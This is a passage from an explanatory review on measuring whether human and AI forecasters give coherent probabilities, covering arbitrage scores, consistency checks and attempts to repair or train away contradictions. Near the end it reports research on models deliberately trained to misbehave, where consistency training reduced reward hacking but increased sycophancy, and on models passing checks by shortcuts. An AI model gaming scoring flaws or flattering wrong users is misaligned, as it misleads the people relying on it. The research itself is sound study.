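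The first half is easy to prove. If the prices come from one distribution, then every bet and every combination of bets has an average profit of zero under that distribution. A combination that won in every possible case would have an average profit above zero, so no such combination exists. The second half matters more for testing. It means, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out, that a search for sure profits covers everything the laws of probability require of the answers collected. A model that passes cannot fail any other test of coherence on the same answers.

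To write the theorem as a formula, let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the stated probabilities of the events $E_1, \dots, E_n$. Split the possible outcomes into cells $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_m$ so that each event either covers a whole cell or none of it. In the stock example there are three cells: the lower part of the range, the upper part, and everything outside. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if $E_i$ covers $\omega_j$ and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor who stakes $b_i$ on each event, with negative stakes for tickets sold, makes a profit in cell $\omega_j$ of

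$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

According to the theorem, there are cell probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$, none negative and adding up to 1, with

$$p_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} M_{ij}\,\pi_j \quad \text{for every event } E_i,$$

if and only if no choice of stakes makes the profit positive in every cell.

A forecaster can be coherent and still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent.

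### Tests on human forecasters

Psychologists looked for a related fault in people. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked one group of forecasters how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was to fall within six. Daniel Kahneman had predicted the deadline would barely affect the answers. He expected people to weigh the arguments for and against the regime's survival and report the result as a probability, which would be attribute substitution.

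The researchers put the question to ordinary volunteers and to "superforecasters", the top performers in a series of forecasting tournaments. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) describes how the organizers picked them out each year and placed them in elite teams. The last column of the table shows what the six-month answer would be if the regime faced the same risk in the second three months as in the first.

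| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months | Within six months, at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The volunteers' answers are technically coherent, because the longer window must have at least as high a probability as the shorter one, and 41 percent is above 40. But they imply that the regime had a 40 percent chance of falling in the first three months and, if it survived those, less than a 2 percent chance of falling in the next three. Few people would have given so low a figure if asked. A third question, about months four to six alone, would probably have exposed the contradiction, because the probabilities of the regime falling in each half must add up to the probability for the full six months. The Assad case was also unusually extreme. On the other questions Mellers and colleagues studied,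 volunteers responded to the length of the window, though less than they should have.

Philip Tetlock, who ran the tournament team with Mellers, describes another case of substitution in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015). Forecasters had to estimate the chance that French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He says some people with strong views read this as "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The best forecasters listed several ways polonium could have got there and gave a higher probability. The investigators did find evidence of polonium.

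Other researchers used incoherence to decide how much to trust each expert. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) deals with the problem that simple averaging works properly only if every expert gives coherent answers to every question, which real experts often don't. One remedy is to replace each expert's answers with the nearest coherent set. If someone gives rain a 70 percent chance and no rain a 50 percent chance, the nearest coherent pair is 60 and 40. The average can then give less weight to experts who need larger corrections. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) develops this kind of weighting, which requires no record of an expert's past performance. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) applies both correction and weighting to nearly half a million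 estimates that about 16,000 people made about events in the 2008 US presidential election.

*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019) comes closest to the two-format test. It compares probabilities that people state directly with probabilities that the researchers calculate from relative judgments, such as how many times likelier one event is than another. This reverses the procedure for rivers, which derives comparisons from stated values. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that weighting by coherence can also reduce accuracy, especially in its most extreme forms.

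### Early tests on machines

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, were among the first to run such checks on language models' forecasts. They wanted a way to find mistakes in systems whose answers people can't verify. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the football World Cup but a lower chance of getting through the group stage, people can tell before the tournament begins that the model has made a mistake.

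One of their checks closely resembles deriving a change from levels. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long outdated, to forecast sporting records for successive years. The world record for the 100 meters can fall or stay the same but can't rise, so subtracting one year's forecast from the next year's should never give a positive number. Both models gave series of forecasts that moved in the wrong direction.

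Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a player has only one legal move, making that move can't change who is winning, but the engine's score changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3 percent of 400,000 cases. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning either, but the scores differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of 200,000 random positions without pawns. Differences above 0.5 were rare, occurring in 0.01 percent of the forced moves and 0.09 percent of the rotated or mirrored boards. The researchers found up to nine times as many bad cases when they used a search program to look for them instead of drawing positions at random. Testing a language model with randomly drawn questions may likewise miss its worst contradictions.

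### Four common checks

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to ten kinds of check. The table shows four of them. Its questions, some reworded, come from that paper and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026). $\Pr(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ if $A$ happens.

| Check | Example questions | What coherence requires |
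|---|---|---|
| Negation | (A) Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? (not A) Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | $\Pr(A) + \Pr(\text{not } A) = 1$ |
| Consequence | (A) Will Nvidia's stock close below \$140 on any day in 2026? (B) Will it close below \$150? | $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$ |
| Conditional | (A) Will Canada adopt a national AI policy before 2028? (B if A) If so, will the US pass a law on AI in energy management before 2028? (A and B) Will both happen? | $\Pr(A)\Pr(B \mid A) = \Pr(A \text{ and } B)$ |
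| Expected evidence | (B) Will the space industry's yearly revenue exceed \$1 trillion by the end of 2027? (A) Will Democrats win the House in the 2026 midterms? (B if A, B if not A) What if they do, and what if they don't? | $\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A) + \Pr(B \mid \text{not } A)\Pr(\text{not } A)$ |

Filbry and colleagues put the first two pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, in separate chats. It gave the Democrats a 50 percent chance of winning and everyone else 55 percent. It also gave Nvidia a 90 percent chance of closing below \$140 and an 80 percent chance of closing below \$150, although a stock that closes below \$140 has also closed below \$150.

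The expected-evidence check compares a model's direct answer with one derived from its answers to several other questions. Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 60 percent chance of winning the House, and gives the space industry a 20 percent chance of reaching the target if they win and 10 percent if they lose. The derived probability is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.16$. If the model answers 25 percent when asked directly about the target, its answers are inconsistent whatever probability it gives the election, because 25 percent is higher than both conditional probabilities.

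The other six kinds are paraphrase (two wordings of one question must get the same answer), four checks on questions joined by "and" or "or", and a longer version of the conditional check. Paleka and colleagues also suggest asking for the probabilities of two events and, separately, which event is more likely, but they didn't run this check. It would be the two-format test of the rivers with probabilities in place of lengths.

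### Scoring one check at a time

A yes-or-no verdict on each check would be too strict. Paleka and colleagues point out that an election model is not worthless just because it gives a candidate 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on the next. A tester also can't simply report how much money a bettor could make, because a bettor who found a sure profit at fixed prices could repeat the bet and win any amount.

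They solve this by treating the forecaster as a *market maker*, a dealer who changes the price of a ticket as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from $x$ to $r$ earns $\ln r - \ln x$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-r) - \ln(1-x)$ if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. Once the trader has moved all the prices to coherent values, no guaranteed profit remains. The score for the check is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

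For negation, let $x$ be the stated probability of the event and $y$ the stated probability of its negation. The trader moves the prices to $r$ and $1-r$. The total profit is

$$\ln\frac{r}{x} + \ln\frac{r}{1-y} \ \text{ if the event happens, and } \ \ln\frac{1-r}{1-x} + \ln\frac{1-r}{y} \ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

Raising $r$ increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is as large as possible when they are equal. Solving for $r$ and putting it back into either expression gives

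$$V(x, y) = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{x(1-y)} + \sqrt{(1-x)\,y}\right).$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.6$, the sum in the brackets is $\sqrt{0.20} + \sqrt{0.30} \approx 0.9949$, so $V \approx 0.010$. The trader makes this profit by lowering the price of the event from 0.5 to about 0.449 and the price of its negation from 0.6 to about 0.551. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first ticket and gains 0.1166 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second. The profit is about 0.010 in both cases.

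Paleka and colleagues use this value as the threshold for failing any check. It corresponds to giving the two main American parties a combined 110 percent chance of winning a presidential election. The researchers took some questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write others from news articles. The next table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, failed five of the checks.

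| Check | Failures, forecasting sites | Failures, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% |

The failure rates for paraphrase and negation can be compared directly because the two checks use the same scoring formula, apart from swapping $y$ for $1-y$. The model contradicted itself about as often on paraphrases as on negations, so chance variation and sensitivity to wording could explain nearly all the negation failures, without any special difficulty with the word "not". The failure rate for consequence is low because that check requires only that one number be no larger than another, which a model answering at random would satisfy about half the time.

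### Scoring a whole set at once

Checks that compare only a few answers at a time can miss a contradiction among a larger set. Suppose four non-overlapping ranges cover every possible outcome, and a model gives each range a probability of 0.30 and its complement 0.70. All four negation checks pass because each pair adds up to 1, but the probabilities of the four ranges add up to 1.2 when they should also add up to 1.

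Andrews and Sarkar avoid this by searching for the best Dutch book against all the answers together. To keep the profit finite, they leave the prices fixed and limit the total stake to one unit:

$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The inner part finds the bettor's worst outcome for each set of stakes, and the outer part picks the stakes that make the worst outcome as good as possible. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. By de Finetti's theorem, $\ell(p)$ is zero exactly when the answers are coherent.

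The number has another meaning, which doesn't involve betting. Andrews and Sarkar show that

$$\ell(p) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{i}\ \Big|\,p_i - \sum_{j} M_{ij}\,\pi_j\,\Big|,$$

so the arbitrage profit is the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent, where the largest change to any one answer counts as the size of the correction. In the stock example, raising 0.4000 and 0.3833 by 0.0111 each and lowering 0.8167 by the same amount makes the parts add up to the whole.

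The two scores can rank contradictions differently. Here they are for three pairs of answers to a question and its negation.

| Event | Negation | Sum | Moving prices (Paleka and colleagues) | Fixed prices (Andrews and Sarkar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.050 |

The score with fixed prices depends only on how far the sum is from 1, so it is the same for the last two pairs. The score with moving prices is more than five times as high for the last pair, because it weights errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. Paleka and colleagues wanted this property because a 1 percent chance and an 11 percent chance warrant very different precautions, and they criticized the scores in Fluri and colleagues' study for lacking it. The linear program lacks it too, but it uses every logical connection among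 the answers.

A betting check can catch a forecaster that other checks miss. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes the paraphrase, negation and expected-evidence checks. But a bettor could divide all the possible outcomes into four ranges that don't overlap and sell this forecaster a ticket on each for 0.50, with the winning ticket paying 1. The bettor would collect 2 and pay out 1, a profit of 0.25 per ticket.

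Adding questions cannot lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new ones. Comparing two models is therefore fair only if both answered the same questions.

### How incoherent the models were

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 "stock-days". They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones, and the researchers asked for the probability of each event in a separate session. Every prompt listed the stock's 60 previous daily returns but not its name.

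The study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, but 345,500 of them came from GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. The other 14 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered each of the 14 questions once per stock-day. The study therefore compares many models on one simple task but examines only GPT-OSS-120B in detail.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6. Rounding can't explain these profits, because the models gave four decimal places, and rounding at that precision produces a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent. Its average profit was 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much and not far below the 0.25 that results from answering 50 percent to everything.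 Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed by more than chance would explain.

The models' ranking may depend partly on the settings. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning mode, and they have not shown that the ranking would stay the same with a different prompt. They also chose GPT-OSS-120B for the detailed work because it had seemed especially coherent in earlier trials on other data.

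When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B 16 more questions about two stocks jointly, such as whether both would end up in the lowest range, the profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the original profit. Extra questions can only raise the profit, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions, each with four about the ranges of one stock and four about joint events. In the "linked" sets, the four joint events were the parts of one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, they belonged to different events. The profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021. Linked sets contain one more equation that the answers must satisfy, which gives the same errors another way to show up, so the model need not find linked events any harder to reason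 about.

The method also works when nobody will know the outcome for years. Andrews and Sarkar asked about the return on a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead. The average profits were between 0.0070 and 0.0080, at least three times the average for the next day's return.

### What changes the answers

Random variation between replies creates some gaps, but it is not the main cause. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same number all five times for 95 percent of the questions, and averaging the five replies before computing the profit reduced the profit only modestly. Changes to the rest of the prompt mattered a great deal.

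| Change to the prompt or procedure | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| State how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count those frequencies itself, then adjust them | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two events together, neither containing the other | Higher |
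| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

The second row is surprising because observed frequencies always add up to 1, so a model that reported them unchanged would be coherent. But the model was also told to adjust the frequencies. It had to count and adjust afresh in each session, and may have done so differently each time.

The researchers also inserted seven remarks that should not have affected the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a comment that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent. At least six of them raised the profit significantly, and the largest increase was about tenfold. The two remarks with the largest effects were that the user felt optimistic about the stock, and that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70 percent.

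A number like 70 percent could do this. Suppose a model would give an event 30 percent and its complement 70 percent, and the remark pulls each answer a quarter of the way towards 70. The answers become 40 and 70, which add up to 110. The tester adds the two answers, so the full bias remains in the total, whereas subtracting one from the other would remove a shared bias, as it did for the gloomy respondent.

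When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions in one prompt, the remaining incoherence was about the size of rounding error. The model evidently could make its answers fit together, but usually didn't when asked the questions one by one. Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast with real forecasting questions, using 30 small tests on three models, ten each of negation, consequence and paraphrase. When the questions in a test were asked in separate chats, the models failed more than half the time in almost every combination of model and check. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 10 percent of the tests, and Gemma 4, a smaller open model from Google, failed one of the 30.

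The failure rates across chats are probably too high. Filbry and colleagues counted any difference as a failure, even 30 percent against 35, and asked each question only once, with some randomness in the replies. At least one of their paraphrases also changes the meaning, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But these problems affect both settings, so they don't explain why the failures nearly disappeared within one chat. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models know the rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs that carries over between conversations. The models may instead have adjusted each new answer to fit the previous ones, even if the first was a poor guess.

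## Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

A forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be inaccurate. But contradictory answers can't all be right, so we might expect models that contradict themselves less to forecast better. Researchers have tested this by comparing consistency with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes (1 if an event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

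### Comparing different models

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built from eight 2024 language models, with and without written reasoning, on questions whose outcomes were already known. They left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25. For each check, the table shows the correlation between the forecasters' arbitrage profits and their Brier scores. A positive number means the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column shows whether always answering 50 percent would pass the check.

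| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles | Always 50% passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | no |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | no |
| $\Pr(A \text{ or } B) = \Pr(A) + \Pr(\text{not } A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.20 | 0.63 | no |
| $\Pr(A \text{ and } B)$ within its limits | 0.68 | 0.54 | yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | yes |
| $\Pr(A) + \Pr(B) = \Pr(A \text{ or } B) + \Pr(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.20 | 0.02 | yes |
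| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | yes |
| $\Pr(A \text{ or } B)$ within its limits | 0.14 | −0.24 | yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | yes |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

On the news questions, the three checks that an always-50-percent forecaster fails have the highest correlations with accuracy. A forecaster can do well on the other seven by staying close to 50 percent, which usually makes forecasts less accurate, so it makes sense that those checks are weaker indicators of accuracy. The pattern is weaker on the questions from forecasting sites, where one of the three checks has a correlation of only 0.20.

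The results for individual checks also vary with the set of questions and the measure of incoherence. Forecasters that were more coherent on negation were more accurate on one set of questions and less accurate on the other. For the expected-evidence check on questions from forecasting sites, the correlation was 0.20 with Paleka and colleagues' measure based on betting and 0.77 with their measure based on statistical testing.

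Some of the overall correlation arises because some models are better at everything. Paleka and colleagues also compared the models' Brier scores with their error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The correlation between Brier scores and exam errors was 0.55 for questions from the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. For coherence, the correlations with Brier scores were 0.62 and 0.49. Coherence predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam that doesn't involve forecasting, and with so few forecasters the difference could be due to chance.

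Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship in their stock market test. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between arbitrage profit and the Brier score was 0.91. The models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and the difference between two models was larger than chance would explain in 32 of the 105 pairs, compared with 101 pairs for arbitrage profit. Arbitrage profit would therefore be useful for choosing between models if it tracked accuracy. But some of the models had training data from after the dates they were forecasting, so they may have known some of the outcomes.

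Some of the 0.91 also comes from arithmetic. A forecaster that gives 50 percent to each of the 14 events in this test has a Brier score of 0.25. The nearest coherent answers are 25 percent for an event that covers one of the four ranges, 50 percent for two ranges and 75 percent for three, and they score 0.214. Both scores are the same whatever the stock does, so the improvement of 0.036 requires no knowledge of the stock. Yet it is almost twice the difference between the best and worst of the 15 models. Mistral Small 3.2, which was almost as incoherent as this forecaster, probably lost some accuracy in this way.

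### Comparing one model's answers

If we compare a model's more coherent answers with its less coherent ones, differences in general ability between models can't explain the result. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) made this comparison for seven recent models. Each model read short fictional case files and answered questions about them in separate sessions.

In one file, three news sources reported on whether a textile plant would close. The direct question asked for the probability that it would. Other questions asked how likely one of the sources, a newspaper, was to be careful or careless, and how likely the plant was to close in each case. Their correct answers give a derived probability of

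$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

Potash built the files from known probabilities, so both the direct and the derived answer had a correct value to compare with.

In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash measured gaps in log-odds, which give more weight to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. When the gap was above 0.5, which is about 12 percentage points for probabilities near 50 percent, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. Part of this relationship is automatic, because two answers can't be far apart unless at least one of them is far from the truth. Difficult files could also cause both large gaps and large errors. Even so, a tester who doesn't know the correct answers can use a large gap as a warning that the direct answer may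 be far off.

The gap didn't show which answer to trust. The derived answer was closer to the truth only 39 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the gap was large, the derived answer was closer in 64 percent of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5. Derived answers were more reliable for comparisons of rivers and other factual subjects, where they need only two recalled figures. Here they need at least four estimates, and judging whether a newspaper is careful was at least as hard as judging whether the plant would close.

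The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two large gaps and Claude Opus 5.5 had only four, too few to learn much about what a large gap means in the strongest models.

### Forecasts that are possible but implausible

*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a 2026 FutureSearch study, reports that strong forecasting systems rarely fail simple logical checks outright. FutureSearch, which builds and sells AI forecasting systems, therefore looked for combinations of answers that are logically possible but hard to believe. In its example, a forecaster gives Russia an 8 percent chance of invading a European country other than Ukraine and a 7 percent chance of invading Austria. These answers are coherent because Austria is one of those countries and 7 is less than 8. But they imply an 88 percent chance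 that Austria will be among the targets if Russia does invade another European country. A sensible correction would raise the 8 slightly and lower the 7 a lot.

FutureSearch tested nine agents, which are language models set up to search the web and read dozens of pages before giving a forecast. FutureSearch already knew the outcomes of the events in the questions, but the agents could search only a frozen copy of the web from before each event. A reviewing model then read each agent's forecasts in date order and changed answers to related questions when they were implausible together. The consistency score is the reviewer's average change per question, in percentage points.

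On 1,430 yes-or-no questions, this score had a rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate, and the reviewer moved its forecasts the least, by 0.96 points per question. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate, and the reviewer moved its forecasts the most, by 2.04 points. The consistency score separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents by more than chance, compared with 22 for the Brier score. FutureSearch hopes to use the score for forecasts that no one can check for decades.

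With only nine agents, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.4 to 0.97 even if the agents were independent. They are not, because several use the same model with different settings or software. Claude Opus 5's training data extends to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch looked for signs that the agent already knew the answers and found none, but still calls that agent's result more provisional than the others. No outside group has replicated the study. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page covers the same benchmark but takes its results from FutureSearch.

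A bigger problem is that the consistency score depends on the reviewer's judgment. Logic does not rule out 7 percent for Austria, so the reviewer has to decide that the figure is too high. A reviewer that forecasts well would probably change a poor agent's answers more than a good agent's, even if it ignored how the answers fit together. The score might then mostly measure how far an agent's forecasts are from the reviewer's opinions. To test this, the reviewer could revise each forecast without seeing the others. If those changes predicted accuracy as well as the consistency score does, agreement between related forecasts would explain little of the result.

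FutureSearch acknowledges that an agent could get a perfect consistency score by answering 50 percent to everything, so the score is useful only if each forecast is reasonable on its own. Today's best systems probably meet that condition, since AI forecasters now do about as well as leading human ones. FutureSearch reports in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that its own system scores better than the median superforecaster on one benchmark. Metaculus found a statistical tie between professional forecasters and the best bots on questions from May to August 2026.

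### Repairing incoherent forecasts

If incoherence makes forecasts worse, repairing it should make them better. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, the program generates a logically related one, such as its negation, and gets a probability for each from a language model. It then adjusts the two probabilities to the coherent values that a trader would move them to, and returns the adjusted probability for the original question.

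They tested it on GPT-4o-mini, using the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. The model became more coherent on the checks they used for the repairs, especially when they repeated the process, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

A single round of repair doesn't even guarantee coherence on the targeted check. Suppose a model answers 50 percent to a question, 60 percent to a paraphrase of it, and 70 percent to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For the original question, the program combines 50 and 60 percent to get about 55 percent. For the first paraphrase, it combines 60 and 70 percent to get about 65 percent.

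Mathematically, repairing inconsistent forecasts guarantees some improvement in accuracy. For example, a repair changes the earlier forecasts of 70 percent for rain and 50 percent for no rain to 60 and 40 percent.

| Outcome | Squared errors before | Squared errors after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.09 and 0.25 | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| No rain | 0.49 and 0.25 | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

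The average squared error falls by 0.01 whether or not it rains. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier proof that moving to the nearest coherent answers always lowers this average. The proof covers only the average, so a single answer can still get worse. If it rains, for example, the change from 70 to 60 percent made the forecast for rain less accurate. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to the original question, which can become less accurate even when the set as a whole improves.

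Dragonevskiy also applied a logical repair to a small language model's answers to factual questions. Accuracy rose from 53 to 61 percent on pairs of statements and their negations, but fell from 50 to 47 percent on pairs of paraphrases.

FutureSearch's repair did better, improving the Brier scores of all nine agents by between 0.0003 and 0.0031. Four of these improvements were statistically significant. The improvements are small, but 0.003 is about the difference between second and fourth place on the company's leaderboard. On the forecasts that the reviewer changed, the average improvement was 0.0048. Agents whose forecasts needed more changes tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

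The reviewer could do this because it had information beyond logic. If there is an 8 percent chance that Russia will invade another European country, any figure from 0 to 8 percent for Austria is logically consistent. Choosing well within that range requires facts about geography and politics, such as that Austria does not border Russia and that other countries are more likely targets. A logical repair of the rain forecasts can only adjust the 70 and the 50 equally, because logic doesn't show which is the worse guess.

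The reviewer can also carry information from one question to another. Forecasts of OpenAI's revenue and of when it will go public depend partly on the same assumptions, so an agent that has researched one question may have found something relevant to the other. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* describes the repair as a way to find such common causes and apply one view of them everywhere.

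FutureSearch's experiment shows that a model's answers to related questions, together with general knowledge of the world, can help correct one another. It doesn't show that coherence by itself makes forecasts better, because a capable second forecaster might have improved the answers anyway.

### Training models to be coherent

A developer can train a model to give coherent answers instead of repairing them afterwards. Andrews proposes using arbitrage profit as a penalty during training, which would not require knowing how the forecast events turned out. Andrews and Sarkar add that developers could encourage models to think about related events before answering, since their test model became almost perfectly coherent when it saw all the questions together. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that developers train models on how well sets of related answers agree, as well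 as on each answer separately.

None of these researchers treats coherence as enough. Andrews's proposed penalty is zero for any coherent set of probabilities, no matter how inaccurate. Pres and colleagues warn that a model could learn to avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers, so they would also train it to be helpful and specific.

Training can also remove a contradiction by changing either answer. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its behavior matches its stated rules. If those rules call for refusing a request but the model complies, training can make it refuse or make it state a looser rule. Similarly, a model that gives a greater length for the Danube than for the Rhine, but answers that the Rhine is longer, could become consistent by wrongly giving the Rhine a greater length.

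Dragonevskiy tested a coherence penalty on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The penalty applied whenever a bettor could make a sure profit from the model's answers to a statement and its negation, or to the same statement in two formats. In the first experiment, the penalty nearly eliminated contradictions between statements and their negations. But in two of the four training runs, the model's accuracy on questions that required several steps of reasoning fell to the level of guessing. Dragonevskiy found that training could fail by leading the model to give every statement a probability of 50 percent, or to become very confident in answers that were consistent but false.

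A second experiment also penalized the model for inaccurate probabilities on statements that Dragonevskiy knew to be true or false. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with one trained on facts alone. Incoherence is the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. The figures for the trained models are averages over ten runs.

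| | Original | Trained on facts alone | Trained with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence, negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Incoherence, two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on multi-step questions | 73% | 94% | 91% |

Most of the failures disappeared, although one of the ten runs still clearly failed. Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but no more coherent. The two added penalties then removed almost all contradictions between statements and their negations, with little effect on accuracy. So although coherent models tend to be more accurate, training can change either property without much change in the other. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four failed badly on factual questions. Dragonevskiy had tuned the settings on the small model, and they did not work well on the larger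 one.

Training a model to forecast accurately has mixed effects on its coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast events and then ran consistency checks from Paleka and colleagues. Arbitrage profit, a measure of inconsistency, fell by 15 percent overall and by 67 percent on the consequence check, but rose by 46 percent on the negation check.

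Training a model to agree with itself can also reinforce bad behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani started with 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They applied seven methods that make a model's answers agree across wordings, formats or repeated attempts. This is a broader aim than making probabilities coherent. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored. But they increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, more often than they reduced it. Africa and Mani suggest that such training weakens behavior that varies between prompts and strengthens behavior that is already stable. Their further tests indicate that much of the reduction in reward hacking came simply from retraining the models on their own answers.

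A model that relies on a shortcut can also give consistent answers. For example, a model that judges rivers by their fame could learn to give famous rivers greater lengths. Its direct and derived answers would then agree, even though it still wouldn't be using the real lengths. Once developers train a model to pass a consistency check, passing it is much weaker evidence that the model knows the relevant facts.

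Testers can partly protect against this by keeping some kinds of check out of training. In Dragonevskiy's second experiment, the model also became more coherent on chains of comparisons (A is higher than B, and B is higher than C), although it had not trained on them. This result is better evidence of general improvement than the model's results on negation. Paleka and colleagues suggest also having a second model search for new checks that the first is likely to fail.

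A forecasting product can hide contradictions even if nobody has trained the underlying model to avoid them. *World Modeling*, the documentation for FutureSearch's repair feature, says that the feature pulls later forecasts towards earlier ones. It recommends turning the feature off to compare two versions of a question or to ask the same question several times.

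## Other explanations for a gap, and how to tell them apart

A gap can have causes other than attribute substitution. It may come from noise or from deliberate misreporting. The respondent may also have read the question differently from the tester, or know much more about one item than the other. The direct answer may be sound while the levels are poor, or the respondent may have no settled view to report.

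### Reading the question differently

People who say they drive better than average may only mean that they drive well. Moore (2007), in *When good = better than average*, argues that vague answer scales encourage this. Even respondents who can make the comparison have to decide what "much better" means, and how good or bad the performance was in itself influences that decision.

Moore showed 114 students two people's scores on a ten-question quiz. The scores were 8 and 9 on an easy quiz, and 1 and 2 on a hard one. The students rated each person against the other on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "the same". If one person is rated above 4, the other should be rated equally far below it, so the two ratings should average 4.

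| Labels on the scale | Average rating, easy quiz | Average rating, hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
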